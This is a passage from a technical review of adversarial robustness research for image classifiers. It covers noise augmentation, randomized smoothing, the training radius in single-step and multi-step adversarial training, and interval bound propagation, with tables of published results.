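The fall from 0.91 to 0.51 between no noise and level 0.1 is harder to interpret. It suggests that weak noise made the networks less robust, but the attack may just have been more effective at finding their errors. The attack follows a single gradient direction, and noise training makes the learned function smoother, so the gradient may point more directly at the nearest error. An attack with many steps would help to distinguish these explanations.

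The same networks were fairly robust to random perturbations. Sutton and colleagues took the test images that their attack could make ordinary networks misclassify, and gave each one 2,000 random perturbations five times as long as its shortest successful attack. For the median pair, only 2.6% of these images were misclassified under any of the 2,000 perturbations. When the perturbations were ten times as long as the shortest successful attack, the figure was 41%.

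They prove that this is what to expect near a flat boundary, because the chance that random noise crosses it shrinks exponentially with the number of dimensions. The effect depends on a margin between the data and the boundary, without which random noise causes errors at a rate that doesn't vanish in high dimensions. A classifier can therefore pass a random-noise test with a margin too small to stop an attacker.

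### How errors under noise predict the nearest error

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, start from similar geometry and reach a more favourable view of noise training. Suppose that the boundary near an image is flat and that Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ causes an error with probability p. The Euclidean distance from the image to the nearest error is then

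r = −σ Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.1 and p = 1%, the nearest error is at 0.23. A typical noisy copy of a CIFAR-10 image is 5.54 away from the original, so an attacker needs a perturbation only one twenty-fourth as long.

To test the formula on real networks, Ford and colleagues found the σ at which a network misclassifies 1% of an image's noisy copies, then used PGD to search for the nearest error. For most CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images, the distance to that error was close to the prediction. Training on Gaussian noise increased both the noise the networks tolerated and the distance to the nearest error. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training also increased both, but it increased the distance more and the tolerated noise less than noise training did. They conclude that noise training moderately improves adversarial robustness.

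The formula also supports the suspicion that Sutton and colleagues' attack was weak. In one of their examples, 83 of 2,000 random perturbations with a length of about 19.4 made a network misclassify a cat. For a flat boundary, that error rate puts the nearest error at about 0.61, but their attack needed a length of 1.94. (The boundary could also be curved, in which case the estimate is off.)

The gain is moderate because reducing the error rate under noise from 1% to one in a million only doubles the distance, from 0.23 to 0.48. If all the weights have the same size, these distances correspond to ℓ∞ levels of 1.1/255 and 2.2/255. Reaching 8/255 would require an error rate of about 10⁻⁶⁷ at σ = 0.1.

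Trained networks are far from such error rates. For a CIFAR-10 network trained and tested at σ = 0.1, about 40% of test images had an error rate of at least one in a thousand. At σ = 0.15, another network trained for 200 passes reached 99.9% accuracy on noisy training images but only 77.5% on noisy test images. This suggests that large networks aren't limited by capacity under noise on CIFAR-10.

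The next table gives the ImageNet results in per cent. For each training image, Ford and colleagues drew the noise strength at random between 0 and the level shown.

| Gaussian noise level σ | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean training images | 91.5 | 90.8 | 89.9 | 87.7 | 86.1 | 84.6 |
| Clean test images | 75.9 | 75.5 | 75.2 | 74.2 | 73.3 | 72.4 |
| Noisy training images | – | 89.0 | 85.7 | 78.3 | 71.7 | 65.2 |
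| Noisy test images | – | 73.9 | 70.9 | 65.2 | 59.7 | 54.0 |

Even the strongest noise lowered clean test accuracy by only 3.5 points. One likely reason is that the random strengths included a lot of weak noise. Another is that a network can average over more pixels in a larger image. Accuracy on noisy test images still fell to 54.0%, so many errors remained for an attacker to find.

#### The MNIST exception

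On MNIST, a network can be protected against attacks without being protected against noise. Ford and colleagues found that the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues handled most kinds of noise worse than an ordinary network did.

| Test images | Ordinary network (%) | Adversarially trained network (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 99.2 | 98.4 |
| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.3 | 96.9 | 78.2 |
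| 20% pepper noise | 81.4 | 27.5 |
| Noise along the 100 main directions of variation | 63.3 | 47.1 |
| Random small distortions of shape | 89.5 | 93.2 |

MNIST pixels are mostly close to black or white. A network can resist small ℓ∞ attacks by rounding each pixel to whichever is nearer, and this network seems to do so. Rounding at 0.5 removes any change of up to 0.3 from a pure black or white pixel. But Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3 pushes about 5% of such pixels past 0.5, and rounding then turns a moderate change into the largest one possible. The formula fails here because rounding is far from linear.

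Testing on noise is still an easy way to check a claimed defence. Ford and colleagues tested several published ImageNet defences, such as JPEG compression and random resizing, that other researchers had already shown to fail. The defences had made attacks harder to compute without removing the nearby errors, and none improved accuracy under Gaussian noise.

### Adding noise at prediction time

Randomized smoothing uses noise in a different way. The defender adds it to every input at prediction time:

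1. Train a base classifier, usually on noisy images.
2. For a new input, make many noisy copies and classify each one.
3. Return the most common answer.
4. Use the size of the majority to calculate a radius within which the answer can't change.

Let ρ be the probability that the base classifier gives the right answer on a noisy copy. For Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, the table of guarantees in Yang, Duan and colleagues (2020), in *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes*, gives a certified Euclidean radius of

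σ Φ⁻¹(ρ)

This is Ford and colleagues' formula again, with p = 1 − ρ. It is an estimate for an ordinary network, since it assumes a flat boundary, but a guarantee for the smoothed classifier, whatever the base classifier looks like. The guarantee holds because, among base classifiers with the same ρ, one with a flat boundary loses votes fastest as the input moves, and even that one keeps its majority up to this radius.

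Sutton and colleagues object that certifying robustness with random noise takes a number of samples that grows exponentially with the dimension, because so few random perturbations cause an error. The objection is fair when the goal is to find an ordinary network's errors by random search, but smoothing doesn't need to find them because it guarantees the majority vote over noisy inputs, not the base classifier.

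The number of samples does limit the radius. Yang, Duan and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies per image and allowed a failure probability of 0.001. Even if every copy gets the same answer, this shows only that ρ is at least 0.99993, so the radius can't exceed about 3.8σ. Doubling that limit at the same σ would take hundreds of trillions of copies per image.

#### Should the training noise match the prediction noise?

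The defender chooses the prediction noise, so the test noise is known. The certified radius depends on how well the base classifier handles that noise. As in the Siedel grids, the question is which training noise gives the best accuracy under a known test noise.

Yang, Duan and colleagues tested whether a mismatch could help. They thought that noise with more of its probability near zero might be easier for a network to remove. On CIFAR-10, they trained networks on several kinds of noise and tested each network on every kind, always at σ = 0.5. Each network had the highest clean accuracy when the prediction noise was the kind it had trained on. (Clean accuracy here means that nobody attacks the image, although the defender still adds noise.)

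This is good evidence for matching the kind of noise, but it doesn't show that the strength should match too. Uniform noise with the same variance would have a level of 0.87, nearly six times the highest level in the Siedel grids. Networks in those grids did slightly better under strong noise when they had trained with noise one step weaker. Smoothing might show the same pattern, but testing this would require varying σ separately in training and prediction.

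Another of their experiments suggests why the kind of noise matters. Convolutional networks were more accurate under uniform noise than under Gaussian noise of the same variance, while a fully connected network did equally well on both. Applying a fixed rotation to the noise, which keeps its length but mixes the coordinates, removed this advantage. The convolutional networks had apparently learned to use the way the noise affects single pixels, which would help less with a different kind of noise. Wang and colleagues had found that robustness carried over well between noise distributions, but it can still be best when the distributions match.

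The most extreme mismatch is to add noise at prediction time to a network that has never trained on it. In *Analyzing Accuracy Loss in Randomized Smoothing Defenses*, Gao, Rosenberg and colleagues (2020) found that smoothing was not effective without noise augmentation, and that noise augmentation gave some adversarial robustness even without smoothing. The first result is expected from the Siedel grid for CIFAR-10, where networks trained without noise were mostly wrong at noise level 0.15, because a vote over noisy predictions can't help much when most of them are wrong.

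Gao and colleagues also prove that above a critical noise level, which depends on the training data, a model trained with noise may no longer be able to fit every training label. This reduces overfitting, so training and test accuracy are closer, but it can lower accuracy on both clean and attacked images. With too little prediction noise, the radius is small, and with too much, the classifier can't tell images apart.

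### The limit on ℓ∞ guarantees

An ℓ∞ attack of level ε can have a Euclidean length of ε√d. To turn a Euclidean radius into an ℓ∞ radius, one has to divide by √d:

σ Φ⁻¹(ρ) / √d

With σ = 0.5 and ρ = 0.99, the Euclidean radius is 1.16. This certifies an ℓ∞ level of about 5/255 on CIFAR-10 and less than 1/255 on 224 by 224 pixel colour images.

Uniform noise does much worse than Gaussian noise against ℓ∞ attacks, even though its samples fill the same cube that the attacker can use. With the same variance and ρ, the formula for uniform noise certifies only about 0.1/255 on CIFAR-10. The guarantee depends on how much the noise boxes around an image and its attacked version overlap, and with 3,072 coordinates that overlap shrinks quickly. In experiments by Yang, Duan and colleagues, spherically symmetric distributions such as the Gaussian certified ℓ∞ robustness better than cube-shaped ones.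 Uniform noise did best against ℓ1 attacks, which limit the total change.

A method that knows only how often the base classifier gives each answer under noise provably can't certify useful accuracy at ℓ∞ radii much larger than the order of 1/√d, where d is the input dimension. This holds for any noise distribution, even one that changes from input to input. The value of 1/√d is 4.6/255 for CIFAR-10 and 0.7/255 for images of 224 by 224 pixels, but these are only rough scales because the theorem leaves a constant factor open. Gaussian noise already has the best possible dependence on d.

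A method might get around the theorem by collecting more information about the base classifier than its vote shares. One such method existed in 2020, but it was about 100 times slower. The theorem also covers only two classes, so a method that uses the structure of many classes might do better. Current methods use only the two most likely classes, so the limit still applies to them.

### Training for probabilistic robustness

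Ordinary noise augmentation gives every random perturbation the same weight. Some newer methods give more weight to the harmful ones, so that the network answers correctly under nearly all perturbations rather than just on average. Zhang and colleagues describe a method that uses conditional value at risk, the average loss over a chosen share of the perturbations around an input, those with the highest losses. With 100 draws and a share of 5%, training would use the average of the five largest losses. A share of 100% gives ordinary noise augmentation, and a share close to zero approaches adversarial training in principle.

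Random sampling alone is unlikely to find the perturbations that an attacker would use, because sampled perturbations are far weaker in practice. For a linear score, the most harmful of 100 random draws is typically about 2.5 standard deviations from the mean, and the most harmful of a million is about 4.9. An ℓ∞ attack on CIFAR-10 can reach 96 standard deviations.

Zhang and colleagues' benchmark supports this. In most cases, adversarial training improved both adversarial and probabilistic robustness more than methods designed for probabilistic robustness. Those methods had higher clean accuracy and a smaller gap between training and test results, but lower adversarial accuracy. Zhang and colleagues conclude that training for adversarial robustness generally also provides probabilistic robustness, but not the reverse. They also derive an upper bound on the gap between training and test loss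 for adversarial training, and part of that bound grows in proportion to the training level.

Wang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 result seems to contradict this, since their noise-trained network beat the adversarially trained one when the test noise matched its training noise. The results may differ because Zhang and colleagues average only over images that a network classifies correctly without noise. Suppose one network classifies 94% of clean images correctly and keeps 98% of those answers under noise, while another classifies 87% correctly and keeps 99.5%. The second scores higher on probabilistic robustness, but it classifies 86.6% of all noisy images correctly, compared with 92.1% for the first. If random noise is the only threat, accuracy under noise over the whole test set is the better measure.

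Papers also disagree about which kind of training takes more compute. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* describes its algorithm for probabilistic robustness as needing considerably less compute than adversarial training. But in Zhang and colleagues' timings, a method that concentrates on the largest losses took about twice as long per pass as PGD training. The compute needed depends mainly on how many random draws a method makes for each image and how many steps the attack takes, so neither kind of training always needs less.

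A hybrid method from 2025 uses an attack to improve probabilistic robustness. It runs PGD from several starting points and trains on the adversarial example that has the largest region of errors around it. Correcting that example should remove many nearby errors too. Zhang and colleagues report that the method combines the advantages of both kinds of training but takes longer.

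## What happens when adversarial training uses a larger or smaller radius than the attack?

Training with a somewhat larger radius than the test attack can raise adversarial accuracy by two or three points, but it usually lowers clean accuracy by much more. Training with a smaller radius preserves clean accuracy but can leave the network with almost no robustness to the test attack. On CIFAR-10, with a test radius of 8/255, several methods had their highest adversarial accuracy when trained at 12/255. That advantage probably comes partly from the training attack being weaker than the test attack at the same radius. A large training radius can also make training fail altogether, especially when each training attack takes only one step.

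### Eight methods under the same attack

In an appendix, de Jorge and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks at 8/255, 12/255 and 16/255 with eight single-step methods, then attacked all the networks at 8/255 using PGD with 50 steps and ten random starts. The methods build on FGSM and differ mainly in how they are meant to keep training stable. GradAlign penalises the network when the gradient of its loss changes direction near an image. MultiGrad uses gradients from several random points around the image, and ZeroGrad ignores the smallest gradient values. Free adversarial training uses the same gradient to perturb the image and to update the weights. RS-FGSM takes its step from a random point in the ball and clips the result back into the ball. The method listed below as "step-length search" tries several lengths for the RS-FGSM step.

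Each cell gives clean accuracy, then adversarial accuracy at 8/255, in per cent.

| Method | Trained at 8/255 | Trained at 12/255 | Trained at 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradAlign | 81.9 / 48.1 | 73.3 / **50.6** | 61.3 / 46.7 |
| N-FGSM | 80.6 / 48.1 | 71.5 / **50.2** | 63.2 / 46.5 |
| MultiGrad | 82.3 / 47.3 | 75.3 / **50.0** | 71.4 / 0.0 |
| ZeroGrad | 82.6 / **47.1** | 78.1 / 46.4 | 75.4 / 45.6 |
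| Free adversarial training | 78.4 / **46.0** | 73.9 / 32.4 | 71.6 / 0.0 |
| RS-FGSM | 84.1 / **46.1** | 65.2 / 0.0 | 76.7 / 0.0 |
| Step-length search | 89.0 / **33.0** | 88.4 / 27.4 | 90.5 / 9.3 |
| FGSM | 86.4 / 0.0 | 80.6 / 0.0 | 77.1 / 0.0 |

On adversarial accuracy alone, GradAlign, N-FGSM and MultiGrad all peak at a training radius of 12/255, 1.5 times the test radius. The gains over matched training are 2.5 points for GradAlign and 2.1 for N-FGSM. Repeated runs differ by less than half a point, so chance probably doesn't explain them. De Jorge and colleagues fairly conclude that every method does best with matched training once clean accuracy counts too.

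With GradAlign, training at 12/255 gains 2.5 points of robust accuracy but loses 8.6 points of clean accuracy. It therefore improves a weighted average of the two only if clean accuracy has a weight below about 0.22.

Adversarial accuracy is clean accuracy multiplied by the share of correctly classified images that survive the attack, which helps explain the peak. For GradAlign, that share is about 59% after training at 8/255, 69% after 12/255 and 76% after 16/255. Clean accuracy falls as the training radius grows, and between 12/255 and 16/255 this loss outweighs the gain in robustness to the 8/255 attack.

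The average for free adversarial training at 12/255 may combine two successful runs with one that collapsed. The standard deviation is 22.9 points, exactly what two runs at 48.6% and one at zero would produce. If so, the two successful runs also beat matched training.

Why does clean accuracy fall? As with the weak features in the two-Gaussian example, adversarial training discourages a network from using predictive patterns that a small attack can reverse. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, measured how useful such patterns are. They perturbed medical images by up to 4/255 so that a network saw a randomly chosen class, gave the images that class as their label, and trained a new network on them. To a specialist, the images would look unchanged and mislabelled. Yet the new network reached 59.2% on unmodified images from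 PathMNIST, a collection of tissue pictures, where guessing gives 11%. (These are balanced accuracies, which count each class equally.)

Adversarial training at 4/255 lowered clean accuracy on PathMNIST from 88.6% to 76.1% but raised accuracy on images with blur, noise and other corruptions from 24.9% to 45.8%. Losing some clean accuracy may therefore be worthwhile even without an attacker, if test images will be more corrupted than training images. Mouton and colleagues used only one training radius, so their experiment can't show how fast clean accuracy falls as the radius grows.

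### Why does single-step training collapse?

The zeros in the table come from catastrophic overfitting, in which the model suddenly loses its resistance to multi-step attacks, often within one pass through the data. The problem doesn't show up in clean accuracy, and accuracy under FGSM may even exceed clean accuracy.

FGSM follows the slope of the loss at a single point for the whole distance ε, so it can miss the most harmful perturbation if the loss curves along the way. Suppose the loss along the step rises to a peak at 6/255 and then falls, like a parabola. A step of 8/255 still achieves 89% of the greatest possible increase, but a step of 12/255 achieves none, and a step of 16/255 lowers the loss below its value on the clean image. The network then trains on perturbations that make its task easier, and training never includes the harmful ones near 6/255. The network can also reduce its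 training loss further by making the loss curve more sharply, which causes later attacks to fail too.

Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, trained a CIFAR-10 network with FGSM at 8/255 and attacked it at several radii. Its accuracy under FGSM was 38.2% at 3/255, 91.3% at 5/255 and 58.1% at 9/255. Under PGD it was below 0.2% at all of these radii. A larger step should normally do at least as much harm as a smaller one, so the network had evidently learned to handle only certain step lengths. Teymourian and colleagues call this epsilon overfitting and attribute it to training perturbations that are large and vary little.

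An experiment by de Jorge and colleagues supports that explanation. They multiplied each coordinate of the RS-FGSM perturbation by a random number between 0 and 1. This avoided collapse at every level they tried and beat the more elaborate step-length search.

Without that change, RS-FGSM fell from 46.1% adversarial accuracy at a training level of 8/255 to zero at 12/255. (The main text of the same paper lists RS-FGSM as already failing at 8/255, which doesn't fit the figure in its table.) PGD training with two steps also collapsed at large levels, but training with ten steps did not.

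### N-FGSM: more noise, but not a larger attack

De Jorge and colleagues proposed N-FGSM to prevent the collapse. It adds uniform noise of up to 2ε to the image, then takes an FGSM step of ε from the noisy image without clipping the result back into the ε-ball. The noise is, in effect, part of the training image rather than the attack.

If noise moves a red value from 120 to 131 and the gradient points upwards, an attack step with ε = 8 on the 0–255 scale moves it to 139. Clipping would return it to 128. Clipping the noise alone would give the same value, so the attack step would have no effect on that coordinate. RS-FGSM limits this problem by keeping its noise inside the ε-ball, but this rules out stronger noise. De Jorge and colleagues found that clipping lowered adversarial accuracy, and lowered it more as the noise grew.

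By the strict definition, N-FGSM has a training level of 3ε, but what matters is how much of that comes from the attack. With noise of up to k and an attack step of α, the expected squared length of the perturbation over d coordinates is

d(k²/3 + α²)

At its default settings and ε = 8/255, N-FGSM produces perturbations with a length of about 2.7 on CIFAR-10, compared with 1.7 for plain FGSM. FGSM would need a level of about 12/255 to produce perturbations that long. GradAlign, which uses plain FGSM steps, had 73.3% clean accuracy when trained at 12/255, while N-FGSM trained at 8/255 had 80.6% with perturbations of about the same length. Random noise reduces clean accuracy much less than an attack of similar size because the effects of the noise mostly cancel.

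Noise alone gives little protection against attacks, so it seems to help in N-FGSM by making the attack step more reliable. After N-FGSM training, as after GradAlign training, the loss around an image was nearly linear, which lets a single attack step work well. The older result that training noise penalises steep functions supports this explanation. The noise also starts the attack from a new point each time, so the network can't learn to handle one fixed perturbation.

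Longer perturbations can't explain the benefit by themselves, because a larger attack step also needs more noise. When de Jorge and colleagues lengthened the step without adding noise, adversarial accuracy stayed at zero. With noise of up to ε, a step of 1.25ε gave 49.7%, but a step of 1.5ε caused a collapse.

The default noise of 2ε isn't always enough. A wide residual network on CIFAR-10 needed 4ε at 16/255. On SVHN, the wide network did better at test levels of 10/255 and 12/255 when the attack step in training stayed at 8/255, smaller than the test attack.

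Teymourian and colleagues found a stronger case of this on PathMNIST. They varied the attack step while keeping the test level at 8/255 and the noise at 2ε. The table gives accuracies in per cent, with a ten-step PGD attack.

| Attack step in training | PathMNIST, clean | PathMNIST, attacked | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5ε | 85.2 | **37.1** | 86.6 | 39.8 |
| 0.75ε | 59.4 | 27.6 | – | – |
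| ε | 74.9 | 18.8 | 79.1 | **48.7** |
| 2ε | 35.9 | 1.2 | – | – |

Halving the attack step lowered adversarial accuracy by 8.9 points on CIFAR-10, but on PathMNIST it nearly doubled adversarial accuracy and also raised clean accuracy. A smaller training attack can evidently be the better choice when the matched one makes training collapse. But the PathMNIST figures may overstate the networks' robustness. Under AutoAttack, a set of four different attacks, the default network's adversarial accuracy fell from 18.8% to 1.9%, and the sweep doesn't include AutoAttack results for the half-length step.

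### Multi-step training above and below the attack

Multi-step training avoids most of these failures, so it shows the effect of the training radius more clearly. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Large Perturbations* (Shaeiri, Nobahari and Rohban, 2020) gives a small grid of CIFAR-10 accuracies, in per cent, for a ResNet-50 under a 200-step PGD attack.

| Test level | Trained at 8/255 | Trained at 16/255 | Trained at 32/255 |
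|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | **87** | 75 | 33 |
| 8/255 | 53 | **56** | 28 |
| 16/255 | 18 | **32** | 24 |
| 32/255 | 1 | 10 | **16** |

Training at half the test level is clearly worse than matching it, by 14 points at a test level of 16/255. Training at twice the test level gains 3 points over matching at 8/255 but loses 8 at 16/255.

The gain at 8/255 conflicts with the single-step results, where training at 16/255 was slightly worse than matching. But the networks in this grid differ in more than their training level. The first column comes from an earlier team's network. The other networks started from weights trained at 8/255 and had only five more passes at the larger level, without the usual random flips and crops. The second network still had 75% clean accuracy, far above the 61% to 63% of GradAlign and N-FGSM at the same level. Five passes may have been too few to reach the solution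 that longer training at 16/255 would produce.

Smaller increases in the training radius bring smaller gains. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) studied multi-step training at 1.1 and 1.2 times a test radius of 8/255. Adversarial accuracy was 51.7% and 51.8% respectively, or 58.7% and 58.8% with additional unlabelled images.

The improvement over matched training was slight but closed the gap to TRADES, a loss that penalises differences between a network's outputs on clean and attacked images. Without the additional images, clean accuracy was 82.1% when training at 1.1 times the test level and 83.6% at 1.2 times. A larger training level should lower clean accuracy, so differences of this size are probably due to chance.

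#### Results from 2026

Teymourian and colleagues report accuracies for training levels from 4/255 to 16/255. Their table doesn't give the attack level, but a comparison with older results shows that it matched the training level in every case. For N-FGSM, their adversarial accuracy falls from 66.4% at a training level of 4/255 to 29.2% at 16/255. De Jorge and colleagues got similar figures, 67.1% and 27.7%, when they attacked each network at its own training level, but 46.5% when they attacked the 16/255 network at 8/255. The fall in the new table therefore reflects stronger attacks, not harm from a larger training level.

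A second table in the same paper covers networks trained at 8/255 and attacked at levels from 3/255 to 17/255. Interpolating between those levels gives a rough comparison with the matched N-FGSM networks.

| Test level | Trained at 8/255 (%) | Trained at the test level (%) | Clean accuracy of the matched network (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | about 65 | 66.4 | 87.4 |
| 12/255 | about 32 | 37.5 | 69.4 |
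| 16/255 | about 18 | 29.2 | 61.2 |

The network trained at 8/255 has 79.1% clean accuracy. That is about 8 points lower than the network trained at 4/255, and it is no more accurate under a 4/255 attack. Compared with the network trained at 16/255, its clean accuracy is 18 points higher, but its accuracy under a 16/255 attack is 11 points lower.

Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, reports a small grid of results for Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale pictures of clothing. The network trained at radius 0.1 had an adversarial accuracy of 73.0% at 0.1 but only 8.4% at 0.2. The network trained at 0.2 did better at both radii, with 75.3% at 0.1 and 68.2% at 0.2, and its clean accuracy was only 1.6 points lower, at 84.4%. Robustness therefore transferred well from the larger radius to the smaller one, although Durgule concludes that it doesn't transfer between radii.

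The training setup may have favoured the larger level. Half of the training loss came from clean images, and clean validation accuracy determined when training stopped. Both choices favour clean accuracy over robustness, and a larger training attack may have partly offset this.

The same study shows why a network needs testing at the attack level that matters. The average final losses of the two adversarially trained networks differed by only 0.052 under attacks of 0.1, but their accuracy differed by 60 points at 0.2. *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training* (2021), an older study of training levels from 2/255 to 8/255, likewise found that different training methods all tended to give similarly low robustness once the attack exceeded the training level.

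#### ImageNet

There is much less evidence for ImageNet, because most experiments there train and test at the same radius. *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (2023) trains with a two-step attack at 4/255 and tests with AutoAttack at 4/255. De Jorge and colleagues also list their ImageNet results at 2/255, 4/255 and 6/255 as matched, but for N-FGSM at 6/255 they used an attack step of only 4/255. That network reached 17.1% accuracy under attack, compared with 16.5% for RS-FGSM and 0.1% for FGSM, which had collapsed. They don't report N-FGSM with a full step of 6/255, so it is unclear whether the smaller step helped.

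### How large can the training level be?

On MNIST, Shaeiri and colleagues found that ordinary multi-step adversarial training stopped working above a radius of about 0.35, where the loss on the attacked training images barely fell. Changing the network, optimiser, learning rate or attack settings made little difference. Training had a similar problem on CIFAR-10 at large radii.

An MNIST classifier could in principle withstand much larger perturbations. Shaeiri and colleagues analysed a simplified model of MNIST in which every pixel is either black or white. Rounding undoes any attack below 0.5, so the best classifier loses no accuracy until the radius reaches 0.5, when the attacker can turn every image grey. Real digits aren't quite black and white, but a failure at 0.35 still looks like a problem with training rather than the data.

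The solution was to start from a network already trained against a smaller attack. Five passes at the larger level were then enough. On MNIST, the network that moved from 0.3 to 0.4 had an adversarial accuracy of 94% at 0.3 and 90% at 0.4, compared with 91% and 15% for the network trained only at 0.3. Both classified 98% of clean digits correctly, so the larger training level did not measurably reduce clean accuracy here. Raising the level by 0.01 in each pass worked slightly better.

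To see why the initial weights mattered, they measured the training loss along a straight line from the initial weights to the final ones. Starting from random weights, the loss curve was convex when the training level was small, but not when it was large. Starting from the robust weights, it was close to convex even at a large level, which made gradient descent easier. Starting from weights trained on clean images didn't help.

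CIFAR-10 was harder, and gradual schedules gave either poor adversarial accuracy or overfitting. Starting from robust weights made training at 32/255 possible, but the resulting network classified only 33% of clean images correctly, so it has little practical use.

Training at such levels has since become easier. De Jorge and colleagues trained N-FGSM from random weights at up to 24/255 without a collapse. When each network was attacked at its own training level, adversarial accuracy was 27.7% at 16/255, 20.6% at 20/255 and 15.3% at 24/255. Clean accuracy fell from 63.2% to 40.2% over the same range. The 2026 method SORA adjusts the length of its attack step to the curvature of the loss. At 16/255 it reached 67.7% clean accuracy, against 61.2% for N-FGSM in the same experiment, but its adversarial accuracy was about two points lower.

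None of these single-step results at 16/255 beats the 32% that Shaeiri and colleagues reported in 2020, although they used a larger network and a different test attack. Progress is clearer in reliability and compute, since N-FGSM needs one attack step per image and doesn't have to start from a robust network.

*Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (2022) describes another approach to large perturbations. The method temporarily shifts the network's weights in a harmful direction during training, so that the final solution doesn't depend on exact weights. To choose that direction, it doubles the size of the perturbation on each image. Returning to smaller perturbations in this step lowered all the measured accuracies. Doubling the perturbation can therefore help in one part of training even when the network doesn't have to resist attacks of that size.

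### When does a larger level only make up for a weak attack?

The training radius limits how far an attack can change an input, but it doesn't determine how much harm the attack does. If the training attack is weaker than the test attack at the same radius, a larger training radius can bring the harm they do closer together. The best training radius then looks larger than the test radius, even though the harm is matched.

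Teymourian and colleagues' results give a rough idea of the size of this effect. They used both FGSM and PGD to attack a network trained with ten-step PGD at 8/255. The last column below gives the level at which PGD does as much damage as FGSM, interpolated from their PGD results.

| FGSM level | Accuracy under FGSM (%) | PGD level with the same accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 5/255 | 64.1 | 4.7/255 |
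| 9/255 | 50.9 | 7.9/255 |
| 13/255 | 40.7 | 10.4/255 |
| 17/255 | 31.5 | 12.7/255 |

By this measure, a one-step attack needs a level of about 9.2/255 to lower accuracy as much as PGD at 8/255. A one-step attack at 12/255 corresponds to PGD at about 9.7/255, or 1.2 times the test level. The peak at 12/255 in the single-step experiments is therefore closer to matching the test attack than it seems, and it is consistent with the marginal gain from multi-step training at 1.2 times the test level. The conversion is approximate because it uses accuracy on test images, and because the training attack acts on a network that is still changing.

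SORA builds this compensation into its design. It draws each coordinate's step at random between zero and a maximum, which Teymourian and colleagues set to 2ε so that the average step is ε. For a linear classifier, this attack shifts the score by the same amount on average as FGSM at ε, so doubling the maximum is a form of matching. When they raised the maximum to 2.5ε on CIFAR-10, the average step exceeded the test level and the usual trade-off between clean and adversarial accuracy returned. Adversarial accuracy rose from 48.7% to 49.4%, while clean accuracy fell from 79.8% to 75.9%.

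Friendly adversarial training, from *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger* (2020), stops an attack soon after it first fools the network. The paper's supplementary experiments on CIFAR-10 and SVHN support the claim that this method can train at larger radii than standard methods. But many of its attacks stop before they have done all the harm that the radius allows, so the nominal training radius overstates their strength.

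Increasing the training radius doesn't fix every weak attack. Step-length search had only 33.0% adversarial accuracy when the training radius matched the test attack's, and larger training radii reduced it to 27.4% and then 9.3%. If an attack fails because the loss is curved, a longer step usually makes it fail more often.

A weak training attack can also make a network look robust at a radius where robustness is impossible. Shaeiri and colleagues trained an MNIST network at 0.5, where an attacker can erase the digit, and measured 80% adversarial accuracy against the attack used in training. Accuracy fell to 30% when the attack took 1,000 smaller steps, and to between 14% and 20% when an attack used the full gradient instead of its sign. The network trained at 0.4 lost no significant accuracy in the same tests.

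A further experiment could repeat the comparison of 8/255, 12/255 and 16/255 with a many-step training attack and test every network with AutoAttack. This would help show whether a larger radius has a real benefit or only compensates for a weak training attack. Levels between 8/255 and 12/255 would matter most. If the best level were then 8/255, the advantage of 12/255 would have come from the weak attack. If it were still higher, limited training data would be a plausible cause, because extra perturbation can also reduce overfitting. Ten-step PGD training takes about ten times as much computation as N-FGSM, so raising the level of a fast attack may still be the practical choice if the lower clean accuracy is acceptable.

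## Should certified training use a larger radius than the one it certifies?

A training radius somewhat above the certified one often raises certified accuracy and lowers clean accuracy. On MNIST, the best training radius in one large comparison was up to twice the certified radius. But few experiments change only the radius. Recent methods also have other settings that have much the same effect, so the right radius depends on those too.

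Certified training produces networks that a verifier, a program that searches for proofs, can prove correct everywhere in a ball around an input. The proof applies to the network itself, whereas randomized smoothing certifies a vote over the network's predictions on noisy copies of the input.

### Interval bound propagation on a small network

Most current methods build on interval bound propagation (IBP), which passes a box of inputs through the network and tracks the lowest and highest value each unit could take. If a layer computes Wx + b, a box with centre x and half-width ε becomes a box with centre Wx + b and half-width |W|ε, where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. Between layers, most networks apply a ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, and IBP applies it to both ends of each range.

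Take an input (0.6, 0.4) with ε = 0.1, and a layer with two units, h₁ = x₁ + x₂ and h₂ = x₁ − x₂.

1. The centres are 1.0 and 0.2. The absolute weights of each unit add up to 2, so both half-widths are 0.2. The ranges are 0.8 to 1.2 for h₁ and 0 to 0.4 for h₂.
2. Neither range contains negative values, so the ReLU changes nothing.
3. Let the margin, the score of the right class minus that of the wrong one, be h₁ − h₂ − 0.5. Its centre is 0.3 and its half-width is 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4, so it ranges from −0.1 to 0.7.

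A negative margin means a wrong answer, so IBP can't certify this input. But the network is right everywhere in the box, because substituting the first layer gives a margin of 2x₂ − 0.5, which never falls below 0.1 there. IBP combines the lowest h₁, which requires x₁ = 0.5, with the highest h₂, which requires x₁ = 0.7, and no single input can have both values of x₁.

Training minimises the worst loss that the final box allows. With cross-entropy, that is log(1 + e^0.1), or 0.74, compared with 0.55 at the centre of the box. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, combined this with the clean loss:

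κ · (clean loss) + (1 − κ) · (worst loss in the final box)

The IBP training runs started with κ = 1 and a radius of zero, then gradually lowered κ and raised the radius to its final value. Without the gradual increase in radius, no MNIST network trained at a radius of 0.4 got above 11.35% accuracy, which is what a network would score by calling every digit "1". On a small MNIST network, a pass through the data took 3.5 seconds with IBP, compared with 1.5 for ordinary training and 8.5 for PGD training.

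### Which radii worked best in 2018?

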